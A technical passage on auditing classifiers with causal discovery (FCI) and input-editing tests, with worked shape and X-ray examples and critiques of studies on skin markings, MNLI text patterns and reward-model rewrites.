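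### Missed associations and false alarms

With few inputs, a test often misses a real association. FCI treats the miss as independence, deletes the edge and uses the deletion to mark other edges. In the shapes example, the triangle is a bystander because circles are associated with triangles but not with the output. With only 200 images, at the threshold of 0.005 that Sani and colleagues used for the shapes, the first test of circles against triangles would miss the association about four times in ten. FCI would then delete the edge between circle and triangle. Without that edge, it couldn't put an arrowhead at the triangle, so T ↔ Ŷ would become T o→ Ŷ, and the triangle would change from bystander to possible driver.

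A more lenient threshold of 0.05 reduces the misses to about 15% but produces more false alarms. One sample in twenty will now show an association between circles and the output purely by chance. FCI then searches for a shape that removes this association when held fixed. If fixing the triangle seems to remove it, as it easily could in 200 images, FCI draws T → Ŷ, as though circles affected the output through triangles. A false alarm followed by a miss has then made triangles look like a cause of the output, when they merely accompany it.

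Such mistakes often produce a graph that contradicts the data. In a sample of 2,000 images, for example, FCI usually misses the fragile association between vertical bars and triangles, deletes their edge and returns C o→ T ↔ Ŷ ←o V. The only path between the vertical bar and the triangle in this graph passes through a collider, Ŷ, which implies that the two are independent. But in the data, triangles appear in 53% of images with a vertical bar and 22% of those without.

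The auditor can therefore check the finished graph by listing the independences it implies and testing each one. It also helps to work out the smallest association each test could have detected. Hahn and colleagues point out that a test can reliably establish independence only if it is powerful enough to rule out even the weakest associations. If a test can detect only differences of 20 points or more, finding none doesn't rule out a 10-point difference.

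The best remedy is usually more inputs. If annotation is too expensive, the auditor can merge rare values, limit how many features a test holds fixed, or prevent FCI from holding the prediction fixed when it tests two features.

### A classifier that never errs

The classifier that reads only triangles gave the opposite answer on a random 10% of images, and FCI correctly returned T → Ŷ. If the classifier never makes a mistake, the output column is an exact copy of the triangle column, and FCI does worse.

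Fixing the triangle makes the circle independent of the output, as before, but fixing the output now also fixes the triangle. Every image with an output of 1 has a triangle, whether or not it has a circle, so the test finds no association between circles and triangles. FCI therefore deletes the edge between them, and it deletes the edge between vertical bars and triangles for the same reason. This leaves the circle and the vertical bar with no edges, so FCI cannot put a tail at the triangle and returns only T o→ Ŷ.

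Faithfulness fails here because the exact copying, not the structure of the graph, makes circles and triangles independent when the output is fixed. The graph again contradicts the data, since triangles appear in 53% of images with a circle and 30% of those without.

Even if the classifier gave the wrong answer on 1% of images, the test of circles against triangles with the output fixed would still miss the association in nearly nine of ten samples of 2,000, though it would almost always detect it in a sample of 20,000.

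The remedy is again to prevent FCI from conditioning on the prediction when it tests whether two features are independent. The circle and the vertical bar then keep their edges to the triangle, and FCI returns T → Ŷ even for the classifier that makes no errors.

The restriction doesn't help when one *feature* determines another, as the scanner determined the grain of the film, or when combinations of features are missing from the data. Before running FCI, an auditor should check whether any feature predicts another almost perfectly and whether many combinations of features never occur.

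### Effects that cancel

Faithfulness also fails when a variable affects the prediction by two routes that cancel out. Suppose half of a hospital's films come from portable machines. Fluid in the lung appears on 40% of portable films and 20% of the others, because sicker patients can't travel to the radiology department. Blur appears on 50% of portable films and 10% of the others. A network flags 30% of films that show neither, and fluid raises that rate by 40 percentage points while blur lowers it by 20. The network then flags 36% of portable films and 36% of the others.

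The network then flags 36% of both groups, because the extra fluid in portable films raises their rate by eight points and the extra blur lowers it by eight. FCI finds that the machine is independent of the prediction and deletes the edge between them. But the machine still has an edge to fluid, and fluid has one to the prediction, so FCI puts an arrowhead at fluid. It does the same at blur. The graph then shows fluid ↔ prediction and blur ↔ prediction, and the auditor wrongly concludes that fluid and blur merely accompany the prediction, when they are its only two causes.

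In a finite sample, a test can miss a dependence even when the effects don't cancel exactly. If the network flagged 38% of portable films and 36% of the others, a test at a threshold of 0.05 would miss the difference in about 85% of samples of 2,000 films. Blöbaum and colleagues note that real data often come close to violating faithfulness.

FCI does not detect this problem because it stops at the first separating set it finds. If the auditor fixes fluid and blur together, the machine is again independent of the prediction. But fluid and blur are both colliders in the graph, so fixing them should have made the machine and the prediction dependent. An auditor should therefore look for every set that separates a pair before accepting a double-headed edge that depends on that pair. The triangle passes this check because circles and the output are independent overall and with the vertical bar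 fixed, but become associated whenever the triangle is fixed.

### Annotation errors

Mistakes in the annotations are harder to detect, because the resulting graph can agree with everything in the table. The original shapes classifier outputs 1 only if both bars are present. Suppose its auditor realises that horizontal bars are missing from the list and has someone record them, but the annotator gets one entry in ten wrong, at random.

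Of 10,000 images, about 1,176 have a vertical bar but no recorded horizontal bar. The annotator missed a horizontal bar in 361 of these (31%), so the classifier outputs 1 for those images and 0 for the other 815. Horizontal bars make triangles more likely, so triangles appear in 62% of the 361 images and 17% of the 815. Triangles therefore remain strongly associated with the output even when both recorded bars are held fixed.

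The triangle keeps its edge even though the auditor has "measured" the confounder. The column contains someone's record of the horizontal bar, and the bar itself is still partly hidden. The marks depend on what else is in the table:

| Shapes recorded | Triangle's edge to the output |
|---|---|
| Circle, triangle, vertical bar | T ↔ Ŷ |
| The same, plus horizontal bar without errors | None |
| The same, plus horizontal bar with 10% errors | T ↔ Ŷ |
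| Triangle, vertical bar, and horizontal bar with 10% errors | T o→ Ŷ |

With circles in the data, the conclusion about the triangle is still correct, but the double-headed edge also implies that a driver is missing, so the auditor might spend a long time looking for one that is already in the table. Without circles, the triangle remains a possible driver.

More data makes this worse. If only 1% of the entries were wrong, the test would detect the leftover association in about half of samples of 2,000 images, and FCI would delete the false edge in the rest. With 20,000 images, the test would almost always detect it, and the false edge would stay.

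Errors in a driver's column can also keep FCI from drawing a definite arrow from the driver to the output. Take the classifier that reads triangles with 10% random mistakes, and suppose the annotator also gets 10% of the triangle labels wrong. Among images recorded as having a triangle, the output is 1 for 83% of those with a circle and 73% of those without. The recorded triangle no longer separates the circle from the output, so FCI can't establish that circles act through triangles, and it returns T o→ Ŷ instead of T → Ŷ.

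The quickest check is to look at the inputs whose output doesn't match the recorded drivers. In the first example, an auditor who opened the 361 images would see a horizontal bar in every one. Having three people annotate each image and using the majority label also helps. If each person is wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. This reduces the 31% to about 10% but doesn't eliminate the false edge. Annotators tend to make the same mistakes on difficult images, so the real improvement would probably be smaller.

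### Selected cases

Selection can also produce a graph that fits its data, as it did with the archive of films and the controls with "no findings". Suppose someone keeps only the images that contain a circle or a horizontal bar, and the auditor hasn't recorded horizontal bars. Among these images, the output is 1 for 36% of those with a circle and 87% of those without. Holding the other recorded shapes fixed doesn't remove this association. As with the nodules in the archive, the correct graph for these images has an arrow from the circle to the output, although the classifier ignores circles.

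An association between two features that should be unrelated can be a sign of selection bias. The computer draws circles and vertical bars independently, but in the selected sample 45% of images with a circle have a vertical bar, compared with 87% of images without a circle. In an X-ray audit, an association between a finding and an administrative detail that can't affect it would suggest that something influenced which films entered the sample.

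Data that arrive over time can have the same problem. *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors* (Verma, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) points out that when data arrive in batches, such as weekly records from a website, a batch may not be a random sample of the whole population and can distort the learned graph. An auditor who uses one week of a hospital's films should check whether another week gives the same result. But if the films from both weeks were selected by the same rule, both results will contain the same mistake, so it is more informative to draw a new sample under a different rule.

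### How accurate the algorithms are

Simulations can show how much error to expect because the true graph is known. Hahn and colleagues tested IOD, a method that extends FCI to several datasets that don't all contain the same variables. They generated data from 30 five-variable graphs, which they chose to be structurally difficult, and gave the causes fairly strong effects.

The *structural Hamming distance* counts differences between the learned graph and the true one, both in which edges exist and in the marks at their ends. With five variables there are ten pairs and at most 20 differences. When the tests pooled all the available data, the learned graphs differed from the true ones on this measure by about 34% of the maximum with 500 cases (about seven differences) and 17% with 5,000 (three or four).

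These figures make IOD look somewhat better than it is, because it returns a list of graphs and the researchers scored the closest match between that list and the list of correct graphs. The figures also don't distinguish harmless mistakes from those that would make a feature that merely accompanies a prediction look like a cause of it. An auditor with 500 annotated inputs should expect several errors even in a small graph.

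Other methods report different measures, and their scores aren't directly comparable:

| Method and data | What the score counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IOD, 500 cases | Wrong edges and marks, as a share of the maximum | 34% |
| IOD, 5,000 cases | The same | 17% |
| FoundCause, 14 real and partly real datasets | F1: balances correct edges among those reported against true edges found | 0.531 |
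| GPT-4o, asked about pairs of variables in the Asia dataset | Precision: share of reported arrows that are correct | 0.42 |
| The same | Recall: share of true arrows reported | 1.0 |

FoundCause's F1 score appears to cover only the directed edges, so it doesn't measure how well the network detects confounding. Hidden confounders may well be harder to find, as they were for GFCI. CausalArena, a comparison of methods cited by Blöbaum and colleagues, also found that the programs that generate training data for such networks often overlap with those that generate the tests, so a network can do well on the tests without being equally good on real data.

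The last two rows come from Verma and colleagues, who asked language models which variables cause which. GPT-4o reported every true arrow in Asia, a standard test dataset, but most of the arrows it reported were false. GPT-3.5 did worse. Both models are old, and newer ones may report fewer false arrows. The result is still a reason for auditors to be cautious about using a language model to resolve circle marks, because a model that reports too many causal links will label features that merely accompany a prediction as causes of it.

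### Changing the threshold and the test

An auditor should run FCI at several significance thresholds, such as 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05, and with more than one independence test, because a result that depends on one arbitrary setting is weak evidence. The bird study's two lists of features suggest how easily a result can depend on such a setting.

Hahn and colleagues give an example in which the choice of test changes the conclusion. They tested whether two variables were independent given a third, using simulated data divided between two sites. Testing at each site and combining the results gave a *p-value* (the probability of an association at least that strong if the variables were independent) of 0.135. Fitting one model to the data from both sites gave 0.034. The variables were in fact associated, which only the second method detected at a threshold of 0.05 and neither would have detected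 at 0.01.

The mistake affected the rest of the analysis. With the first method, the results from the two sites contradicted each other, and no graph over all the variables could satisfy them. That failure is at least obvious, but FCI normally returns a graph even when its test results conflict, so the auditor has to look for the conflict.

### Resampling

Resampling shows how much a result depends on which inputs were in the sample, but it can't reveal a mistake that affects every sample. If annotators miss 10% of horizontal bars, about 10% will be missing in each resampled dataset, and the false edge between the triangle and the output will appear in nearly every resulting graph. Errors caused by selection, or by a prediction that copies a feature, also persist across resamples.

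Resampling can also make a coincidence look reliable. Suppose a feature has no connection with the prediction, but by chance the original sample shows an association with a p-value of 0.012. Because the bootstrap samples all come from that sample, about 70% of them will also show an association at a threshold of 0.05.

Bootstrap samples also contain repeated rows, which the usual tests wrongly treat as new evidence. Each bootstrap sample combines the chance variation in the original data with the variation from resampling, but the tests allow for only one of these. At a threshold of 0.05, a test will find an association between unrelated variables about 17% of the time on average, instead of 5%. Drawing half the rows without repeats avoids this, although tests on the smaller samples will miss more real associations.

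The auditor should report how often each type of edge appears, instead of combining → and o→ as Sani and colleagues did. If the triangle's edge is double-headed in 60% of the samples and undecided in 40%, the triangle is probably a bystander that some samples are too small to identify. If the edge is double-headed in 50% and directed in the other 50%, the samples conflict and the auditor shouldn't give a verdict.

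### Planted features

One can test how well FCI works on a particular table by adding columns whose status is known. These columns exist only in the table, so the test requires no changes to the images.

The simplest check is to add a column of coin flips, which should have no edge to the prediction. If the auditor tries 100 such columns, one at a time, and 12 of them get an edge, FCI has probably also given false edges to some of the real features.

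Planting a bystander takes slightly more work. Suppose fluid has a strong edge to the prediction. The auditor creates a column that usually matches the fluid column but also depends on a second column of coin flips, and then removes fluid from the table. The planted column can't affect the network, but it shares a hidden cause, fluid, with the prediction. The coin flips serve the same purpose as the circles did for the triangle. FCI should find a double-headed edge between the planted column and the prediction.

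The auditor can plant a driver by inventing a tag and assigning it to films with a probability that depends on two columns of coin flips. A short program then changes the recorded prediction to positive for a random fifth of the tagged films. The network and the program together form a new classifier, and the tag is one of its drivers, so FCI should find a directed edge from the tag to the new prediction.

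The planted columns should be about as strongly associated with the prediction as the real features are. If FCI identifies the planted bystander in only 40 of 100 attempts, its failure to identify a real feature as a bystander is weak evidence that the feature isn't one. The results will tend to be too optimistic, because the planted columns contain no annotation errors and had no influence on which films entered the sample.

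### Comparing sites

The classifier applies the same rule to inputs from every hospital. If the recorded features include every driver, inputs with the same features should receive positive predictions equally often at every hospital. An auditor can check this by adding the hospital as a column in the data. If the hospital is still associated with the prediction when all the other features are fixed, some driver that varies between hospitals is missing or badly annotated.

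The same idea can help check a suspected bystander. In the shapes example, the output is 1 for 62% of images with a triangle and 22% of those without. Suppose there is a second source, identical except that a coin flip decides whether each image has a triangle. There, the output is 1 for 36% of images, with or without a triangle. For the classifier that reads triangles and is wrong 10% of the time, the output is 1 for 90% of images with a triangle and 10% of those without, at both sources.

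However, a driver's association can vary too. If, at a third source, horizontal bars were half as common among images with a vertical bar, the share of those images with an output of 1 would fall from 80% to 40%, even though the vertical bar is a driver. And a bystander's association can stay the same everywhere, as it might with chest drains if all hospitals treat collapsed lungs the same way. Variation between sites is therefore good evidence that the recorded features are incomplete, but weaker evidence about whether any one of them is a driver or a bystander.

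In *All-in-One Image Restoration via Causal-Deconfounding Wavelet-Disentangled Prompt Network*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) used a test of this kind to support a double-headed edge between what a photograph shows and the type of damage it has, such as rain, haze or blur. The two are associated in the data used to train networks that remove such damage. Animals, for example, appear in 39% of the rainy photographs but in none of the hazy or blurred ones. FCI found the double-headed edge, which suggests that a hidden variable affects both content and damage.

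They then divided the data into three "environments" with different mixtures of photographs, one of which contained more rain. In each environment they trained one model to predict the damage from the content and another to generate the content from the damage. If content caused damage and nothing confounded the two, the first model should learn the same relationship in every environment. But its accuracy on rain was 43% in one environment and 28% and 30% in the others. The second model's results also varied, so the researchers concluded that neither variable causes the other.

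Their conclusion is plausible, since the presence of a dog in a photograph doesn't cause rain, but the test adds little support for it. The researchers created the environments by redistributing the photographs. Putting more rainy photographs into one environment makes rain more common there for most kinds of content, so the relationship between content and damage would have changed even if content did cause damage. Accuracy can also differ because the mixture of photographs differs. Results would vary even for a variable that is both a cause and confounded, so variation doesn't rule out causation. Existing environments, such as different cameras or cities, would have made a better test.

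### Reporting every graph that fits

After these checks, an auditor will usually have several graphs instead of one. IOD handles such ambiguity well by returning every graph that doesn't conflict with its test results. An auditor can do something similar by recording each feature's edge to the prediction under every reasonable combination of threshold, test and background assumption.

For the triangle, such a record would show a double-headed edge in most analyses that include circles and an edge with a circle mark in those that don't. The auditor could then report that the triangle is a bystander, and that this conclusion depends on having recorded circles. If a feature is labeled a driver at one threshold and a bystander at another, the auditor should report both results and make that feature one of the first to test by changing it in the input.

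## Testing a verdict by changing the feature

An auditor who can run the classifier on new inputs may not need a graph. With the shapes classifier, the auditor can erase the triangle from a few hundred images and run the classifier again to see whether triangles affect its output. No hidden confounder can explain a difference in output, because the two versions of each image are the same apart from the triangle.

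Edits also need much less data. Suppose a tenth of the association between triangles and the output were causal, so that a triangle raised the chance of a positive output by four percentage points. FCI would usually miss this even with 20,000 images. Erasing the triangle from 300 images would change about 12 outputs, and the chance of seeing no change would be about 1 in 200,000. If none of the 300 outputs changed, the auditor could be 95% confident that erasing the triangle changes the output in at most 1% of such images.

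### When a graph is still useful

Some auditors have only a record of past predictions. The owner may refuse them access to the classifier, or may have replaced it since it made the disputed decisions. A causal graph is then one of the few options left. But this situation may be less common than it sounds, because the auditor also needs the original inputs or annotations of them. An organisation that hands over thousands of X-rays could often run a few hundred edited ones through the classifier too.

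Other features are hard to edit. Nobody can redraw a chest X-ray so that the patient looks ten years older and nothing else changes. A feature like age is also related to so many others that a graph may well leave its edge undecided. Sometimes, though, people can change a feature before they take the picture, as when researchers digitised the same tissue on several scanners.

A graph can also help the auditor choose which edits to make. Testing one feature at a time isn't always enough, because if a network flags any film that has either of two marks, erasing one mark from a film with both won't change the prediction. The auditor may need to edit features together, and twenty features form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, so a shortlist helps. A simple table of associations would also provide one, and whether a graph provides a better one is an open question.

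The graph has a clearer advantage when the list of features is incomplete, because people can edit only the features they have thought of. The double-headed edge between the triangle and the output shows that a driver is missing from the list and that it accompanies triangles. Edits could reveal only that a driver is missing. If the auditor gave every image a vertical bar and erased all circles and triangles, the output would still be positive for 42% of images, so something unrecorded must affect it.

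Editing the input shows only the effect of that edit, not what would happen if the scene itself changed, for example because patients received a new treatment.

For a feature that can be edited cleanly, then, an auditor with access should trust the edits over the graph.

### The paired test

The basic test compares each input with an edited copy of itself:

1. Draw a random sample of inputs that have the feature.
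2. Copy each one and remove only that feature.
3. Make a second copy with an equally large change that leaves the feature alone. This is the control edit.
4. Run the classifier on all three versions and subtract the scores within each input.
5. Report the average difference with a confidence interval, and count how many decisions changed in each direction.

Suppose an auditor erases the metal token from 200 X-rays, and the pneumonia score falls by 4.0 points on average. If the differences have a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.9 to 6.1. The interval is this narrow because the auditor compares each film with its own edited copy. If the auditor instead compared 200 films with tokens to 200 different films without them, and scores varied between films with a standard deviation of 30 points, the interval would extend almost six points on either side of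 the estimate.

Now suppose that erasing a patch of the same size elsewhere lowers the score by 3.2 points. The token accounts for only the remaining 0.8 points, and if the standard deviation of this difference is 12 points, its interval runs from −0.9 to 2.5. Without the control edit, the auditor would have attributed to the token an effect that came mostly from the erasing. DeGrave and colleagues used this kind of control when they compared swapping side markers with swapping random patches.

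The auditor should repeat the test in the other direction by adding the feature to inputs that lack it, because the two effects can differ greatly, as they did for the vertical bar. Large effects in opposite directions can also average to nearly zero, so the individual differences are worth checking.

### Surgical marks on skin

In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested whether the violet marks that doctors draw near suspicious moles affect a network approved in Europe as a medical device. They used three sets of images of the same 130 lesions (23 melanomas and 107 benign moles): one unmarked, one marked, and one cropped to remove the marks.

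| | Unmarked | Marked | Cropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas recognised | 22 of 23 (95.7%) | 23 of 23 (100%) | 23 of 23 (100%) |
| Benign moles classified as benign | 90 of 107 (84.1%) | 49 of 107 (45.8%) | 104 of 107 (97.2%) |

The marks raised the number of false alarms from 17 to 58, an increase of 38 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is about 29 to 48 points, assuming that marking a mole never removed a false alarm. In ordinary clinical photographs, such a difference could arise because doctors mark the moles that look worst. Here the same moles were tested with and without marks, so the marks are a cause of this network's decisions.

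The comparison has no control edit, such as a mark in another colour, so it doesn't show whether the network responds to violet ink in particular or to any dark shape near the mole. The cropped images also produced fewer false alarms than the unmarked ones, so besides removing the ink, cropping must have changed something else that affects the network's output, perhaps the surrounding skin or the size of the mole in the frame.

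A feature that drives a classifier's predictions can do more harm in some settings than in others. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes a study that kept photographs with surgical marks. The researchers thought the marks were probably less of a problem there because every lesion needed removal and none was benign.

### From association to use in a text classifier

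Ravuru and Srivastava automated the whole sequence for text, from suggesting features to editing them. Their main test used the MNLI sentence pairs and two language models trained on them, BERT and RoBERTa. (RoBERTa has almost the same design as BERT, but its developers trained it for longer and on more text.)

First, GPT-4o received 5,000 sentence pairs in batches of 40, without labels. For each batch, it proposed up to five surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair. This produced 625 patterns, of which 172 remained after duplicates and faulty code were removed.

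They then tested each pattern for an association with the labels. To pass, a pattern had to raise the odds of some label by at least half in 70% of the sample, and again in the other 30%. They ranked the patterns that passed and kept the top ten.

They then checked whether each model's *predictions* were associated with each pattern. For example, if "never" is associated with contradictions, a model that relies on it should predict "contradiction" too often for pairs that contain "never" but aren't contradictions. All ten patterns passed this check for both models.

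Finally, GPT-4o rewrote sentence pairs to remove a pattern without changing how the two sentences relate. The code confirmed that the pattern was gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, classified the relation without being given the original label. Ravuru and Srivastava counted a pattern as confirmed if removing it lowered the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than three percentage points on average, with a p-value below 0.01.

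| Pattern | Goes with | Odds ratio | Drop for BERT, in points | Pairs tested | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 | 106 | Both |
| Over half of the words shared | Entailment | 3.18 | 13.2 | 188 | Both |
| Shared words over 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | 11.4 | 141 | Both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 | 93 | Both |
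| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 8.6 | 152 | Both |
| Any negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 | 421 | Both |
| "All", "never" or similar in both, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 10.1 | 47 | BERT |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are", then "no" or "none" | Contradiction | 5.39 | 6.8 | 78 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however", then "never" or "always" | Contradiction | 3.35 | 6.7 | 75 | BERT |
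| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 | 27 | Neither |

(The odds ratio of 2.86 that they mention for "never" belongs to a pattern that covers 21 negation words.)

The edits confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, though both models were trained on the same data and all ten patterns had passed the check on predictions. The odds ratios are also a poor measure of the size of the effect, since the three overlap patterns have some of the lowest odds ratios and the largest drops.

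But the counts of nine and six are uncertain, because the pattern that failed for both models had only 27 pairs. With that few, a test would find an effect of the observed size significant only about a third of the time. The pattern's drop of 7.4 points is nearly the same as the drop for negation, which was confirmed with 421 pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava present this pattern as proof that a model may ignore a strong association, but the result is equally compatible with BERT relying on that association.

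The two models clearly differ on one pattern, which combines "there", "was", "is" or "are" with "no" or "none". On the same 78 edits, BERT's probability dropped significantly and RoBERTa's hardly changed (p = 0.91). For the other two patterns confirmed only for BERT, RoBERTa's p-values were 0.10 and 0.17 in a representative run, with 75 and 47 pairs. Comparing the two models' drops pair by pair would have better tested whether they differ.

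Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that each drop is also an upper limit on the effect of its pattern, because GPT-4o tried to remove all the patterns in a sentence pair at once. They ran a stricter test on a second dataset, of online comments labelled for toxicity. Removing exclamations together with other patterns lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 24 points, but removing only the exclamations had no significant effect.

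### When the cue is part of the meaning

On film reviews, the method found no drivers. It selected ten patterns in each of two datasets, mostly words such as "terrible" and "excellent", and had enough examples to test thirteen of them. Removing those thirteen changed the probabilities by less than one point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because such words express what the classifier is supposed to detect.

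The test shows only that the classifier doesn't need these particular words; it may still use them. Each edit had to keep the review as negative or positive as before, so the rewriter had to express the opinion in some other way. Reviews in the larger dataset average 231 words, which leaves plenty of other evidence. When the researchers instead removed the corresponding directions from the model's internal features, its accuracy fell from 92% to 72%. This is a cruder change, but it suggests that the model does use the information.

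The opposite problem arises when an edit changes the meaning by accident. A human reviewer checked 50 of the accepted MNLI edits and found five that changed or softened the relation, such as by turning "never" into "rarely", though on a more lenient reading all 50 were acceptable. If one edit in ten turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, a perfect classifier would lose nearly all its confidence in "contradiction" on those pairs. Its average confidence in "contradiction" would then fall by up to ten points, more than BERT's drop for negation.

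RoBERTa scored 74% on the HANS test and BERT scored 52%, so RoBERTa should respond at least as strongly as BERT to a real change of meaning. Because RoBERTa barely responded to the edits that removed "there is" followed by "no", a change of meaning is unlikely to explain BERT's drop on that pattern.

### Edits that change too much

Image edits have similar problems. A program that generates X-rays learns from real films, in which chest drains accompany collapsed lungs, so when told to remove the drain it may also reinflate the lung. The edited films would then contain the same association that made the records misleading. Cruder edits avoid this but can leave smears or blank rectangles that the classifier has never encountered, and its response to those may be a poor guide to its response to ordinary films.

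In 2019, Goyal and colleagues proposed measuring the *causal concept effect*, the average difference in a classifier's output between setting a concept to present and setting it to absent. They estimated it with generated images, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on the quality of the generator. For text, Abraham and colleagues built a dataset called CEBaB in 2022, in which people edited restaurant reviews to change one aspect of the meal, such as the food or the service. Researchers can use these edits to check the effects that automatic methods estimate.

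*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to study reward models using imperfect edits. A language model does the rewriting, and when asked to make a text more positive, it will usually correct the spelling too. The method therefore has the model rewrite the text again, back to its original sentiment, and compares the two rewritten versions, which both have correct spelling.

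In an invented example, a reward model gives one point for positive sentiment and three points for correct spelling, and all the original texts contain mistakes:

| Original text | Score of the original | After one rewrite | After two rewrites | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Positive | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 | 1 |

With a single rewrite, positive sentiment seems to add four points to the negative texts and subtract two from the positive ones. With two rewrites, both rows give the correct effect of one point. The problem also occurs in real data. When Reber and colleagues rewrote answers twice, so that each ended with the sentiment it started with, the reward model's scores shifted noticeably.

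The method provably gives the right average under two assumptions. The unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effects of everything else. The first assumption fails if the rewriter softens negative texts more than positive ones. It also fails if each rewrite makes the text longer, because one version has been rewritten twice and the other only once. The second fails if sentiment affects the score only in well-written texts, much as vertical bars matter to the shapes classifier only alongside horizontal ones.

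Rewriting twice would also help with the MNLI patterns. One could remove a negation, have the rewriter put it back, and compare the two rewritten pairs. This would add the control edit that Ravuru and Srivastava lacked, since they compared each rewritten pair only with its original. The comparison wouldn't help if removing the negation changed the relation between the two sentences.

### Letting other features respond

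For questions that require a change to the scene, *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) combines a causal model of the named features, a generator that turns features into an input, and the classifier. An intervention in the causal model first changes the other features, and the generator then produces the matching image.

Their measure, the *probability of sufficiency*, is the probability that adding a feature would have made the output positive, among inputs that lack the feature and have a negative output. In the shapes example, this is 10% for the vertical bar when it is added to the finished image, but 66% when it is added to the scene, because adding a vertical bar to the scene often produces a horizontal one too.

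For a single image, the answer may be only a range. Among scenes with label 0, a horizontal bar appears in 7% of those without a vertical bar and 62% of those with one. These figures don't show which scenes with neither bar would have gained a horizontal bar if a vertical one had been added. For an image with label 0 and neither bar, the probability of that could be anywhere from 59% to 66%, depending on how the drawing program uses its random numbers. Bjøru and colleagues report such intervals when they know the causal model only in part, but their causal models allow no hidden confounders, so an auditor would have to include every common cause of the named features.

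### Changing a concept inside the network

Researchers can also edit the network's internal representation of an image. Image networks seem to represent many concepts as directions in a space of numbers, so researchers try to remove a concept by removing its direction. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to find the smallest sets of concepts that are enough to keep a prediction, and the smallest sets whose removal changes it. Such sets can reveal combinations that single edits miss, like the two marks that are each enough to flag a film.

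They define a clean erasure as one that reduces a concept's strength to zero and leaves every other concept's strength unchanged, but acknowledge that practical methods may change other concepts too. Related concepts are especially likely to change because their directions overlap. Suppose the directions for "chest drain" and "collapsed lung" overlap with a cosine of 0.5, and the drain has a strength of 0.4 in some film. Subtracting the drain's direction until its strength is zero also lowers the strength of "collapsed lung" by 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. If the network responds only to the collapse, its output may still change, and the drain will look like a driver.

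Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, avoid some of these difficulties by building a new final stage that converts the network's internal features into named concepts and computes the output from those concepts alone. They train it so that each concept contributes separately, then measure each contribution by changing one concept at a time. But as they point out, these are effects within the new system, not effects of the input on the output. Their example is a bird classifier that reports red plumage for every cardinal, although its prediction depends on the crest. An auditor could learn that the new system responds to crests without learning whether the original network does.

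### Combining edits and records in one graph

An auditor who has records and edits can put them in the same table, with an extra column marking the edited rows. Suppose the auditor takes a fresh set of images and flips a coin for each one to decide whether it should have a triangle, drawing or erasing one as needed. The table below gives the share of positive outputs for the original images and for the edited set.

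| | Classifier that needs both bars | Classifier that reads triangles |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 36%, 36% | 39%, 50% |
| Images with a triangle | 62%, 36% | 90%, 90% |
| Images without a triangle | 22%, 36% | 10%, 10% |

For the first classifier, the edits change the rate among images with a triangle but not the overall rate, which is the pattern a hidden confounder produces. For the second, the edits change the overall rate but make no difference once the presence of a triangle is held fixed, as expected if triangles cause the output. The extra column serves the same purpose as circles did in the original analysis, but it works better because the auditor controls how strongly the edits change the triangles.

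Several versions of FCI use such columns. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Characterization and Learning of Causal Graphs with Latent Confounders and Post-Treatment Selection* that these versions can give wrong results if researchers discard cases after the intervention. In gene experiments, for example, researchers analyse only the altered cells that pass quality control.

The same thing can happen in an audit. Suppose 40% of films show fluid, and a network flags exactly those films and ignores the metal token. The auditor erases the token from a random half of the films. The erasure leaves a visible smear on half of the erased films with fluid, and the auditor discards those. Of every 100 erased films, 20 with fluid and 60 without remain, so the network flags 25% of them. It still flags 40% of the untouched films, so the token appears to raise the rate by 15 points. Luo and colleagues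 developed a version of FCI that can tell some cases of this kind from real causes, and proved it sound and complete for their setting. With paired edits, a simpler remedy is to discard the original along with its failed copy. The result then applies only to films that can be edited successfully.

The auditor can safely pool edits of triangles with the original images because triangles don't cause any other shape. But the original images show that vertical bars cause triangles. Drawing bars on finished images makes bars more common without making triangles more common, so an algorithm that treated the edit as a change to the scene would wrongly conclude that bars don't cause triangles. For such a feature, the auditor should change the scene or keep the edits in a separate analysis.

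### Features that nobody can edit

If nobody can change a feature, the auditor may still be able to estimate its effect from the records. This requires a visible arrow from the feature to the prediction, and recorded variables that meet the conditions for back-door adjustment.

In the shapes example, this works for the vertical bar if the auditor has recorded the label and the random fault that forces vertical bars into some images. The graph then has a visible arrow from the vertical bar to the output, and the label blocks the only back-door path. Adjusting for the label gives 72 percentage points, the correct effect of changing the scene. The auditor must not adjust for triangles, because vertical bars cause them.

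Without the label and the fault, the edge keeps its circle mark, and the records support only a range for the effect. Vertical bars appear in 45% of images, and 36% of all images have both a vertical bar and a positive output. If every scene had a vertical bar, those 36% would still be positive, but the outputs for the 55% that now lack one are unknown, so the share of positive outputs could be anywhere from 36% to 91%. By the same reasoning, the share could be anywhere from 0% to 45% if no scene had a vertical bar. The effect therefore lies between −9 and 91 percentage points.

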